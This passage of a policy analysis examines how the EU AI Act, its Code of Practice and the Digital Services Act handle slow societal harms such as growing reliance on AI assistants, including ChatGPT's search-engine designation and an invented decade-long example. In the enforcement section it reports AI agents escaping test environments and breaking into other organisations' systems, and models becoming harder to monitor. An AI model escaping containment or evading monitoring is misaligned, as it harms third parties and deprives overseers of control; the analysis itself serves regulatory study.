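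A gradual loss of collective control might count as irremediable under OpenAI's criteria. It would almost certainly not count as measurable, and probably not as severe, because OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks and left it to other policies.

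Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new category covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It resembles the Code's category, which also assumes that someone misuses the model. The framework discusses models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct or shut them down, but not the possibility that operators might no longer want to do so.

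The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for CBRN weapons and for AI systems that automate AI research. The company's separate framework for a Californian law in force since January 2026 covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control.

None of these documents includes an assessment of a slow societal risk. This is limited evidence of what developers assess, since companies revise the documents often and the Model Reports they send to the AI Office may contain more. Some developers also study social effects outside their frameworks. Anthropic's Economic Index, for instance, tracks whether people hand whole tasks to the company's models or work through tasks with them. Such data would be very useful for assessing dependence, but it does not appear to be part of the company's criteria for releasing a model.

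### Deadlines for reporting incidents

After release, developers must report serious incidents. The Code's deadlines start when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| Deadline for the first report | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of a model's weights out of secure storage, by an intruder or the model itself |
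| 10 days | A person's death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights |

The developer updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submits a final report within 60 days. Each report must give the incident's start and end dates, or the best approximation, along with the victims, the harm and the chain of events.

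Only the fundamental rights trigger could plausibly catch a harm that builds up slowly. If a developer finds out that its model has ranked women's job applications lower for three years, it has 15 days to report, even though no single day was worse than another. In the council example, the developer would have trouble completing the form even if it wanted to report, because the decline has no start date and the people affected do not know they have lost anything.

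The Code is more helpful on record-keeping. It requires signatories to keep the documentation of a model's evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after its release, whereas the Digital Services Act requires platforms to keep the supporting documents for their assessments for only three years. A researcher or regulator tracing a change over ten years would therefore have much better material from AI developers than from platforms, if the developers had recorded anything about dependence.

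### Enforcement since August 2026

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that when the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the Code's four specified risks among the large-scale harms that developers must address. This suggests that the Commission thinks the duty extends beyond those four risks.

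The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents providers and 29 August was a Saturday. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

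The safety requests followed a summer in which AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. On 11 September the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order". He said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

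Press reports in October described an inquiry into those incidents. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave Portuguese journalists a slightly different account. She said that all the companies had answered the August requests and that on 6 November the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents themselves. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, which took place in Europe, which models caused them and how the companies have changed their practices.

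Virkkunen also admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and said that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that requests for information always come first but that formal investigations are possible. The companies had filed incident reports, yet she still lacked an overall picture. If the Commission lacks an overall picture of break-ins, which have victims and a reporting deadline, it will know much less about a harm that nobody has to report.

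Whether the Act covers the incidents is in dispute. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it applies to models that escape during testing, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers contest its reach. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release, but a voluntary code can't widen the law. This doubt would not affect a case about slow harm, which arises from models already on the market and in wide use.

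According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), one of the Commission's November questions was about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This kind of change happens gradually, over many releases and at more than one company, and may cause no incident for years. The AI Office can evidently ask about such trends, but this question was about people's control over models, not over their institutions.

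Virkkunen has used broader language. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), on the blog Bot Mutiny, quotes her from the Euronews report as insisting that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". She was talking about agents that had broken into other people's computers, and nothing in the reported requests suggests a wider meaning, though taken literally her words could also cover the council whose members no longer understand their own decisions.

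The AI Office has also opened channels through which others can bring problems to it. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three:

- Anyone may use the complaints tool, but not for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models.
- Employees and others with inside knowledge can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool.
- Firms that build products on someone else's model can complain about its developer.

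In the council example, the maker of the sorting tool could therefore complain about the developer of the underlying model, but the residents whose letters nobody reads could not. The toolmaker has no obvious reason to complain, since the model works well and the council is a satisfied customer.

So far the Commission does not appear to have gone beyond asking questions. In an open letter, which Uuk summarises, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, including evaluating models, imposing fines and removing models from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

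The risks that a developer considered and dropped are the hardest to check, because there are no test results to examine. The AI Office could ask each signatory how it considered democratic processes and concentration of power when identifying risks under Measure 2.1, and why it went no further. Signatories should already have described that process in their Model Reports, so answering would take little work. No public account of the requests mentions such a question.

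## ChatGPT under both laws

OpenAI already has to assess the systemic risks of its newest models under the AI Act, and from January 2027 it will have to do the same for ChatGPT under the DSA. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot subject to the DSA's strictest duties. Unlike a social network, which passes on what other people write, ChatGPT writes its own answers, and a very large number of people now read its answers on public affairs. Lawyers disagree about whether the designation covers all of ChatGPT's answers or only those that draw on a web search.

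### Why the Commission calls it a search engine

ChatGPT can reply from what its underlying model learned in training, or it can search the web and summarise what it finds. Only the search function counted towards the threshold. OpenAI reported that this function had an average of 120.4 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2025 (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026, *Between search and platform*). For the six months to March 2026, the figure was 159.1 million, according to Search Engine Journal, which was about a third higher and more than three times the threshold.

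The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and "returns results in any format". The Commission, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, reasoned that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web" and is therefore "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". Recital 119 of the AI Act supports this by describing a chatbot that searches the web, adds the results to its existing knowledge and produces a single answer from several sources.

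Some lawyers were unconvinced. Joan Barata of Católica University in Porto told Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* in October 2025 that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of the DSA's three main categories of intermediary. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini of Tilburg University explains that the DSA assumes an intermediary is essentially neutral towards content that other people produce, whereas a chatbot generates most of its own. The words "in any format" resolve part of this objection, since a summary of web pages is a format, but they don't help much with an answer that draws on no web page.

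The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that this might have helped OpenAI, because the law shields platforms from liability for material that users upload, and the label would have implied that a model's output is somebody else's material. Lorente and Gardhouse, of the think tank The Future Society, wanted ChatGPT to carry both labels. They avoid the problem Stan raises by treating only users' prompts and custom GPTs as hosted material. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and can share with everyone. Someone could publish one that is presented as a neutral voting guide but steers people towards one party, which is a familiar platform risk.

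According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, until January 2027. The first platforms published their risk assessments about 15 months after their duties began. If OpenAI takes as long, its first assessment will be public around April 2028, a year after the French presidential election.

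### Where search ends and conversation begins

Stan, relaying a Politico report, uses a local election to illustrate the question of scope. Asking ChatGPT to name the candidates should now fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not, even though it is more likely to change a vote.

The boundary is hard to draw because ChatGPT determines when to search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a figure of 46% of queries for how often it does. For example, a resident might ask who is standing for the town council, and ChatGPT searches the web and lists five people. She then asks which of them would suit someone who wants more cycle lanes and lower taxes, and it answers from that list without searching again. On the narrowest reading, only the first answer comes from the search engine, even though the second depends on it and she has no reason to notice the difference. That reading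 could also reward OpenAI for making ChatGPT search less often, although an answer from memory is more likely to be out of date and usually gives the reader no links to check.

Article 34(1) of the DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system of the search engine, which would bring it under this duty. The Commission has not settled the matter. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that it may examine the functions behind ChatGPT and its related systems "where applicable".

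If the chat function is a related system, OpenAI must assess how whole conversations affect elections, civic discourse and users' well-being, whether or not ChatGPT searched the web. This would include, for example, how ChatGPT responds to requests for voting advice, how firmly it defends a political claim, and whether it adapts its answers to stored information about a user. The Commission could then fault the company for leaving voting advice out of its assessment, as it faulted Temu for neglecting influencers.

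If it is not, Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that Article 34 would still let the Commission examine how the model's design, from training data to the ranking of outputs, affects the information that search users receive. The same model typically writes both kinds of answer, so a political slant in the search answers would probably appear in ordinary conversation too, and a correction to the model would change both. The Commission would mainly be unable to examine effects that develop over long exchanges, such as a user coming to rely on the chatbot's opinion on every public question.

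OpenAI could argue that a "related system" is one that serves the search engine, such as its ranking software, and that chat is instead the main product, with search as one of its features. It could also point to Snapchat, which, as Vermeulen and Lemoine note, the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging service. The comparison is weak because Snapchat's users write the private messages, while OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's replies. The argument about the word "related" is better, but it would exempt chat from scrutiny because chat is the larger part of the product. Reading "related" broadly enough to include chat fits the purpose of Article 34 better, though OpenAI would have a respectable case in court.

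Some uses stay outside the designation on either reading:

- **Other firms' products.** Many companies build their own tools on OpenAI's models through its programming interface. The planning office's sorting tool in the town council example could be one, and its users are not users of ChatGPT.
- **Internal assistants.** An assistant that works only on a ministry's own files is not an intermediary service.
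- **Agents in business systems.** An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision, such as checking permit applications and drafting the replies. An agent that browses the web for consumers inside ChatGPT might count as a related system, but one that runs on a company's or council's own computers would not.
- **Rival chatbots.** Google Search, Bing and ChatGPT are the only designated search engines. A law firm writing on Mondaq expects other assistants with web search to study the designation closely, but each would first have to reach the threshold.

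Much of the delegation that Kulveit and colleagues describe happens through the first three. The DSA may therefore cover the questions citizens ask an assistant about their council, but not those the council asks its own assistant.

### The AI Act's rules for models inside a designated service

The AI Act covers a model in all of these uses, so it might fill the gap. However, its recital 118 is meant to spare companies from doing the same work twice. To the extent that a provider embeds an AI system or model in a designated platform or search engine, the DSA's risk-management rules apply to that system or model. Regulators should therefore presume that the provider has met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified" in the model.

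The presumption is of little use to OpenAI. It covers only "corresponding" duties, and the DSA has no counterpart to the AI Act's rules on testing models, reporting serious incidents or protecting a model against theft. It also applies only to the extent that the model is part of the designated service. OpenAI sells access to the same models to other firms, so it has to assess them for those uses anyway. No article of the AI Act contains the presumption, so it is a weak basis for refusing to answer the AI Office.

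Slow harms could still go unassessed. A company might address false answers about elections in its DSA assessment, then leave ChatGPT's effects on democracy out of its AI Act assessment, arguing that the DSA covers them. Neither assessment would then cover users' growing dependence on the assistant. The exception for risks the DSA doesn't cover helps only if somebody has identified the risk. This is easy for biological weapons, because the Code of Practice requires every signatory to test for them. Nobody runs a comparable test for dependence, so the exception is less useful there.

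*Recital 136* of the AI Act also connects the two laws. The Act requires some providers and users of AI systems to make artificial content recognisable, and the recital explains that this helps platforms and search engines meet their DSA duties, particularly over risks to "democratic processes, civic discourse and electoral processes". Labels are useful when people share artificial content, such as a fake video of a candidate, but they do nothing about dependence on ChatGPT, because its users already know that a machine is answering.

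A study for the European Parliament partly supports companies' complaints about duplication. As MediaLaws' *Two pillars, one ecosystem* summarises it, the two laws require risk assessments in related areas but by different methods, and it is unclear how far one assessment can replace the other. The study recommends joint guidance and, in some cases, mutual recognition. That would save money but make slow harm easier to miss. A DSA assessment starts from a service and its users, while an AI Act assessment starts from a model's capabilities, so a risk that looks negligible in one may be clear in the other.

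### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 gave the AI Office exclusive competence to supervise AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, and AI systems that are part of a designated platform or search engine, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds that the second group includes systems "constituting" such a service. ChatGPT appears to fall into both groups. The new powers have applied since 2 August 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*).

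The Commission therefore supervises ChatGPT under both laws, and the AI Office supervises the underlying models. This reduces the risk, raised in the Parliament's study, that separate authorities might reach different conclusions about the same system. One institution can also compare OpenAI's two assessments and notice if OpenAI has left a risk out of each because it expected the other to cover it.

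The change seems to concern who enforces the rules, without adding any duty to assess the systemic risks of an AI system in everyday use. Under the European Union's new rules, the AI Office has exclusive competence over an organisation that uses an AI system only if that organisation is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. National authorities therefore remain responsible for a council that uses ChatGPT, and for a sorting tool that another firm has built on OpenAI's model. CADE lists further exceptions for law enforcement, border management, some financial institutions and the courts. Institutions in these areas make important decisions about people, and a gradual handover to AI there would matter a good deal. National authorities can still supervise these areas, but each will see only what happens in its own country.

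### Grok inside X

A case against X may show how the Commission interprets "related systems". People can use the chatbot Grok within X, and in late 2025 and early 2026 users were asking it to undress people in photographs. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the proceedings it opened on 26 January 2026. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, and whether X sent it a special risk assessment before launching them, as the DSA requires for features with a critical impact.

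In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) estimates that users created and spread at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images on X. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok or mentioned it as a possible risk. She argues that Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have covered it. If the Commission agrees, the omission is a breach in itself. Vergnolle asks the Commission to set clear limits so that platforms can't choose which integrated services to assess. The Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December 2026.

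A decision on those lines would only partly help with ChatGPT, because Grok was added to a platform that the Commission had already designated, whereas ChatGPT began as a chat function and added search later. An unnamed Commission source drew a similar distinction in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*, saying that the conclusion on ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

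The Commission named illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to well-being as the risks in the Grok case, which does not deal with political information. People can also ask Grok whether a politician's claim is true during the public argument about it, but the new investigation does not seem to cover how this affects civic discourse.

### Evidence for a first assessment

OpenAI could draw on existing research to assess ChatGPT's political risks. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority tested four chatbots, including ChatGPT, as voting guides. It gave them profiles of fictitious voters whose opinions matched the parties' programmes and asked which party suited each voter. In 56% of cases the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. For one chatbot the share was over 80%. Some other parties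 hardly ever came first, even for voters whose opinions matched theirs exactly.

The test suits a regulator because the right answer is known in advance and anyone can repeat it with a newer model. A company that had never run a similar test would struggle to call its assessment diligent. The test does not show how many people asked a chatbot for voting advice or followed it, and the companies have since replaced the models. But a chatbot that favours the most prominent parties does so for everyone who asks, so even a small tilt would expose many voters to the same bias.

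In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how well AI assistants report the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, rated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was seriously deficient in 31%, for example because the assistant attributed a claim to an outlet that had not made it, and 20% contained major inaccuracies. The broadcasters compete with these assistants for an audience, so an independent replication would be useful. The study's main strength is its range of languages, since a company that tests mainly in English could miss problems in other languages.

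Neither test covers the effect on news organisations when people read the assistant's answer without visiting their sites. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and advocacy group, is using the DSA's access rights for vetted researchers to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results, undermine media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites. This harm can occur even if no answer is false, and it would build up over years. Article 34 lists media pluralism among the fundamental rights at risk, so the Commission could pursue it without arguing that it affects civic discourse.

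The existing figures all suggest that AI answers reduce clicks to websites, but they vary in quality. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that people clicked on a search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it did not. Some of that gap may come from the kinds of question that trigger a summary. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites a finding that chatbots' click-through rates are 95.7% lower than those of traditional search. That figure comes from the company TollBit through a publishers' association, which has an interest in the result. The same article reports that publishers expect their search traffic to fall by 43% over three years, but this is a forecast by people worried about losing that traffic.

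As partial evidence to the contrary, Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT sent 25 million visits to news websites between January and May 2025, up from 1 million a year earlier. That is still only 5 million a month. Even if all of them had come from the EU, that would be roughly one visit a month for every 24 people who used ChatGPT's search function there in mid-2025.

### Dependence on one assistant for political information

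Lorente and Gardhouse come closest to describing dependence itself as a risk to civic discourse. They write that a traditional search engine prompts people to scan several sources, while ChatGPT offers "a single, coherent answer". This saves effort but discourages people from comparing sources, checking claims and thinking critically. Over time, they argue, the resulting "epistemic passivity" could subtly distort how people take in facts and judge opposing arguments. They present this as a plausible mechanism and do not measure it.

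There is a good textual case that OpenAI must at least assess this effect. Article 34 covers foreseeable harm, and the effect is foreseeable now that researchers have described it in print. Under the reasoning in *Amazon*, the risk is systemic because the service reaches 159.1 million people, more than a third of the EU's population. The problem of many contributors is also smaller than usual, because if people switch from many newspapers and websites to one assistant, a single company can observe much of the change.

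The strongest objection is that the comparison may overstate how well people informed themselves in the past. Many people never compared sources, and some who would have read nothing about a council decision may now ask ChatGPT to explain it. A plain explanation could make them better able to take part. The Board's caution about stretching the concept of civic discourse too far also applies here, since a regulator should not treat a convenient way of learning about politics as harmful merely because it is new. Nobody has yet produced the long-term comparison of users and non-users that would settle this, and the answer may well depend on whether people use the assistant as a starting point for reading or as a substitute for it.

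Such uncertainty is a reason to assess the risk, but a poor basis for ordering OpenAI to make major changes. Some modest measures would be defensible without that evidence, such as showing sources with opposing views on contested questions and making the links prominent. An order to give "balanced" answers would face the *Meroni* objection. Christoph Schmon of the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned in The Insider's *OpenAI способна настроить ChatGPT в соответствии с требованиями ЕС* that badly chosen adjustments could easily harm users' freedom of expression and information.

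OpenAI's choice of measures will largely determine whether a first assessment can detect dependence. Suppose that in three years journalists repeat the broadcasters' test and find significant problems in 10% of answers instead of 45%. An assessment based on accuracy would show that the risk had fallen by more than three-quarters. But over the same period people might have stopped opening the sources, because the answers were usually right. To notice that, OpenAI would also need to measure, for instance, how often users who ask about politics open a source, ask for an opposing view or question the answer. It could compile these figures from its own records, starting with the first assessment to give later ones a baseline.

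Outsiders will find this harder to check than they did on social networks. Almost nothing that people ask ChatGPT is public, so the right to collect public data will give researchers little. They will need vetted access to OpenAI's data, and OpenAI will have good privacy reasons to resist sharing conversations in which people discuss their politics. Aggregate counts would avoid most of that problem, but only OpenAI can produce them.

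## A worked example of growing reliance on AI assistants

This invented case can show where each law would and would not apply to gradually growing reliance on AI assistants. Reliance grows for ten years, and no assistant fails, lies or breaks a law.

### The invented case

In this example, the share of EU voters who learn about candidates only through an AI assistant rises from 5% in 2028 to 45% in 2038. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems should be in force during this period. Three companies each serve a third of these voters. The assistants' answers are accurate, and the voters are happy with them.

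Over the same years, public offices let AI systems draft their decisions on benefits, permits and fines. Officials change or reject 30 of every 100 drafts in 2028 but only 2 in 2038. All these figures are made up to keep the arithmetic simple, and none is a forecast.

No single voter here has much to complain about, but Smuha (2021) explains in *Beyond the individual* why there may still be harm. She distinguishes harm to individuals or groups of individuals from "societal harm", which damages an interest that everyone shares. For example, people who never go to court still have an interest in honest courts. She describes societal harm as usually cumulative.

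Smuha also gives three reasons why individuals rarely go to court over it. They may not know anything has happened, their own loss may be too small to justify the expense, or they may have agreed to the practice because it benefits them. All three apply to a voter who gets a quick, accurate answer.

Some of these voters would otherwise have read nothing, but by 2038 each company's assistant is the only source on candidates for 15% of the electorate. If one assistant began to describe a party slightly less favourably, the voters who rely on it would have nothing to compare it with. They have lost the safeguard of a second source, even if nobody ever exploits its absence.

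### Why no company reports a change

Suppose that each company treats a change as material only if its own share of voters moves by at least 5 percentage points in a year. Neither law sets such a figure, but a company has to choose some threshold, and this one would not look unreasonable.

The total rises by 40 points in ten years, or 4 points a year. Each company's share rises from 1.7% to 15%, or about 1.3 points a year, so each company finds "no material change" ten times in a row. A less even rise would probably give the same result, because three equal companies would each gain 5 points in a single year only if the total jumped by 15.

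The result depends on which year the company compares with and whose users it counts:

| Count | Change from the year before | Change since 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| One company's share | 1.3 points, so it never reaches 5 | Passes 5 points in 2032 |
| All three shares together | 4 points, so it never reaches 5 | Passes 5 points in 2030 |

Adding up the shares does not help if each year is compared only with the previous one. A fixed baseline makes the change visible in either row, and the combined count shows it two years earlier. The combined count becomes essential with more companies. If ten companies shared the same voters, each would gain only 4 points over the whole decade, so none would reach 5 points even when compared with 2028.

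A company could look at relative growth instead, but that has the opposite fault. The share of voters who depend on its assistant grows by 80% in the first year and by about 10% in the last. If the company reported any rise of 25% or more, it would report in the first three years, when few voters depend on the assistant, and then stop.

Yearly surveys have a similar problem. If a company asks 1,000 voters each year, chance alone can easily move its result by 2 points, so even an honest company could not be sure that a rise of 1.3 points was real, though it could be quite sure of a rise of 13 points.

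A fixed baseline has its own drawback, because it treats the starting year as normal. Nobody chose the way people learned about candidates in 2028 as an ideal, and earlier generations moved from newspapers to television without anyone concluding that the change had to be reversed. Passing the line should therefore require a company to examine the trend but not to undo it.

### Each element of the two laws

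| Element | Voters who rely on assistants | Officials who accept drafts |
|---|---|---|
| DSA: a designated service | Holds for a large assistant that searches the web | Breaks, since an office's internal tool is not an intermediary service |
| DSA: a listed risk | Holds if reliance foreseeably harms civic discourse, elections or media pluralism | Not reached |
| DSA: a duty to assess | Holds for each company's share, breaks for the total | Not reached |
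| DSA: a duty to mitigate | Weak, since users can move to a rival | Not reached |
| AI Act: a model with systemic risk | Holds if the assistants run on leading models | Holds if the drafting tools do |
| AI Act: a risk specific to high-impact capabilities | Probably breaks | Doubtful, but stronger for difficult legal drafting |
| AI Act: market impact and spread along the value chain | Holds through reach | Holds if many offices use products built on one model |
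| Code of Practice: a duty to analyse the risk | Breaks, since the developer may list it and drop it | Breaks for the same reason |
| AI Act: a serious incident to report | Breaks, since nothing malfunctions | Breaks for the same reason |
| AI Act: human oversight of high-risk systems | Does not apply | Holds for some decisions |

The DSA can cover the information voters receive because a designated company supplies it. Officials' reliance on AI assistants mostly falls outside both systemic-risk duties, and the only rules that clearly apply to it are elsewhere in the AI Act.

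### Voters' information under the DSA

Even the first element holds only for large companies. The example has an electorate of 360 million, roughly that of the EU. An assistant that served only these voters would have 44.4 million users in 2036, just below the 45 million threshold, and would cross it in 2037. Real assistants have many other users, and ChatGPT has already passed the threshold, so it is fair to assume that all three companies are under the DSA's strictest duties from the start. With ten equal companies, the assumption would be much less safe.

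The companies could not rely on accurate answers alone as a defence, because Article 34 also covers risks from ordinary use by satisfied users. Treating the chat function as a "related system" would also help the Commission, because voters will ask about candidates there as well as in the search function.

The chain weakens when a company rates the risk. It has to weigh severity and probability for its own service, where a rise of 1.3 points a year looks minor. The Commission could request information from all three companies, add up the answers and see the 40-point rise. It would then have to show that a diligent company should have looked for the trend, although nobody had told companies what to look for in a year without an election.

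Guidance for ordinary years could start with the indicators and benchmarks that Liberties and EPD have requested. When they scored the 2025 reports, the two groups asked whether each company treated civic discourse as a "continuous democratic infrastructure" and whether it explained year-to-year changes with data or only with a new method. Liberties wrote an earlier paper, *Identifying, analysing, assessing and mitigating potential negative effects on civic discourse*, to influence guidelines the Commission was due to issue in August 2024. Its topics include echo chambers, influencers and the quiet demotion of political posts. For the invented case, guidance would also have to set a baseline year and a question that every company asks its users in the same words.

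The main drawback is rigidity. Liberties and EPD concede that the variety of the first reports could reveal problems that a fixed template would hide. The guidance would also face the constitutional objection if it described what healthy debate looks like as well as what to measure.

The Board's yearly report is the natural place for a combined figure on reliance. According to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*, the first report drew on data from the platforms. The Board therefore can't calculate a combined figure if the platforms don't measure reliance.

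Smuha comes closest to proposing a remedy. She wants a public body to collect and publish independent information on how AI affects society, much as the European Environment Agency does for the environment. Such a body could survey voters directly. This would also avoid counting people who use two assistants twice, which happens when company figures are added together. If three companies each reported 15%, but 6% of voters used two of the assistants, the true total would be 39%, not 45%.

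Surveying voters every year would be cheap, but getting the companies to work together would be harder, because usage figures are commercially sensitive and rivals that exchange them risk breaking competition law. The companies could send the figures to the Board instead. Once responsibility is shared, each company may also wait for the others to act.

**Action by several companies at once.** Suppose one company redesigns its assistant to urge people to read other sources, and the share of voters who rely on it falls from 15% to 9%. If 4 of those 6 percentage points switch to the other two assistants and the rest go back to newspapers and websites, total reliance falls only from 45% to 43%, even though the company has lost two-fifths of these users.

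Article 45 of the DSA offers a partial answer. When a significant systemic risk concerns several designated services, the Commission may invite them to draw up a joint code of conduct, with commitments and regular reports on the results. All three companies could promise, for example, to show the sources of every answer about a candidate. CMPF regards such codes as one of the most important tools for reducing risks to media pluralism and debate, and suggests that future codes could clarify how the DSA and the AI Act fit together. But the codes are voluntary, and the most reluctant company would strongly influence what the others agreed to.

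### Voters' information under the AI Act

The condition that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities is the hardest to meet, because even a mid-range model can summarise a candidate's programme. Even if the leading models of 2028 start the trend, they will probably be ordinary by 2031, when 17% of voters rely on assistants and the share is still rising.

The Commission could try to get around this by designating a widely used model under Annex XIII. Carey points out that the Act does not make clear whether the Commission must consider all the criteria in the annex or how it should weigh them. This gives the Commission discretion, and it can also amend the criteria itself, for example by adding a measure of how many people use a model as their only source on public affairs.

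The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) proposes a "dual trigger" that combines tests of what a model can do with benchmarks of how safe it is. That would improve on counting computations, but it would not measure reliance, since a very safe assistant could still be the only source for 54 million voters.

Designation would also be burdensome, because a developer following the Code would have to assess the risks of chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the other specified risks for a model that the Commission had designated only because of its popularity. Designation on that basis would still not fit the capability-based definition of systemic risk unless lawmakers amended the Act, as Hacker and colleagues propose.

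**A cumulative criterion in the Code.** The Code of Practice could deal with the baseline more easily than the Act, because it already contains much of what is needed. It requires a developer to state in its Model Report the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold (Samwald et al.). A developer could write that its reasons would no longer hold once a quarter of voters rely only on AI assistants, whoever makes them. In the invented case, that would happen in 2033.

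The Code does not require developers to choose that condition, and some of its rules favour comparisons over short periods. Developers review their frameworks every 12 months and look 12 months ahead. They may also compare a new model with a "safe reference model", which can be an earlier model whose risks they have already assessed and accepted. If each new model can serve as the reference for the next, ten small increases can each pass. The Code does not require developers to update the reference this way, and they could instead keep comparing with a model from before July 2025. A cumulative criterion would require that fixed comparison for harms that build up slowly.

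The combined count is easier to arrange. When developers list possible risks, they must take into account relevant information that the AI Office sends them or publishes. If the AI Office published a yearly figure for combined reliance on all assistants, every signatory would have to consider it, without any amendment to the Code. Without that figure, a developer that extrapolates its own adoption, as the Code's recitals encourage, will project 15% for 2038 and miss the other 30 percentage points.

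Smuha criticised the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act for judging each high-risk system in isolation and ignoring the cumulative and long-term effects of widespread use. A cumulative criterion follows from that criticism, though she wrote before the Code existed and was discussing another part of the law.

The main drawback of such a criterion is false alarms. Over ten years people will use assistants for many more things, and most of those changes will be harmless. A criterion that caught all of them would lead to the same vague paragraphs that a long list of compulsory risks would. The criterion would have to be limited to a few interests, such as democratic processes, and somebody would have to choose them. A developer that disliked the choice could leave the Code.

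### Officials who stop changing the drafts

The two systemic-risk duties fall short in different ways when officials use AI to write drafts. A public office knows how many of these drafts its staff change, but has no duty to assess systemic risks. The model's developer may have that duty, but usually cannot see what happens to a draft after the model writes it.

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems fill part of the gap. They apply to systems used for listed purposes, including deciding who receives public benefits and certain uses in policing, migration, education and the courts. Under Article 14, the provider must build the system so that people can oversee it, understand its limits, override it and stay alert to "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Under Article 26, the office that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,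 training and authority.

In the invented case, these rules cover decisions on benefits but not building permits, most administrative fines, or the assistants that inform voters. CMPF notes that systems intended to influence elections or people's votes count as high-risk, but an assistant that only answers questions has no such purpose.

A system for a listed purpose may also be exempt from the high-risk category if it only performs a preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. The provider makes that judgment before it puts the system on the market. In 2028, when officials change 30 drafts in 100, the provider might plausibly describe drafting as preparatory. By 2038 officials adopt 98 drafts in 100 unchanged, and the provider's judgment no longer describes what the system does.

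Where the oversight rules do apply, they cover officials' ability to intervene but not whether they continue to do so. Smuha describes officials who may lack the knowledge to judge a system's output, and whose backlogs are so large that a thorough review becomes "a mere source of delay". An office could meet the letter of both articles by training its staff and giving them an override button, even if they approved nearly everything.

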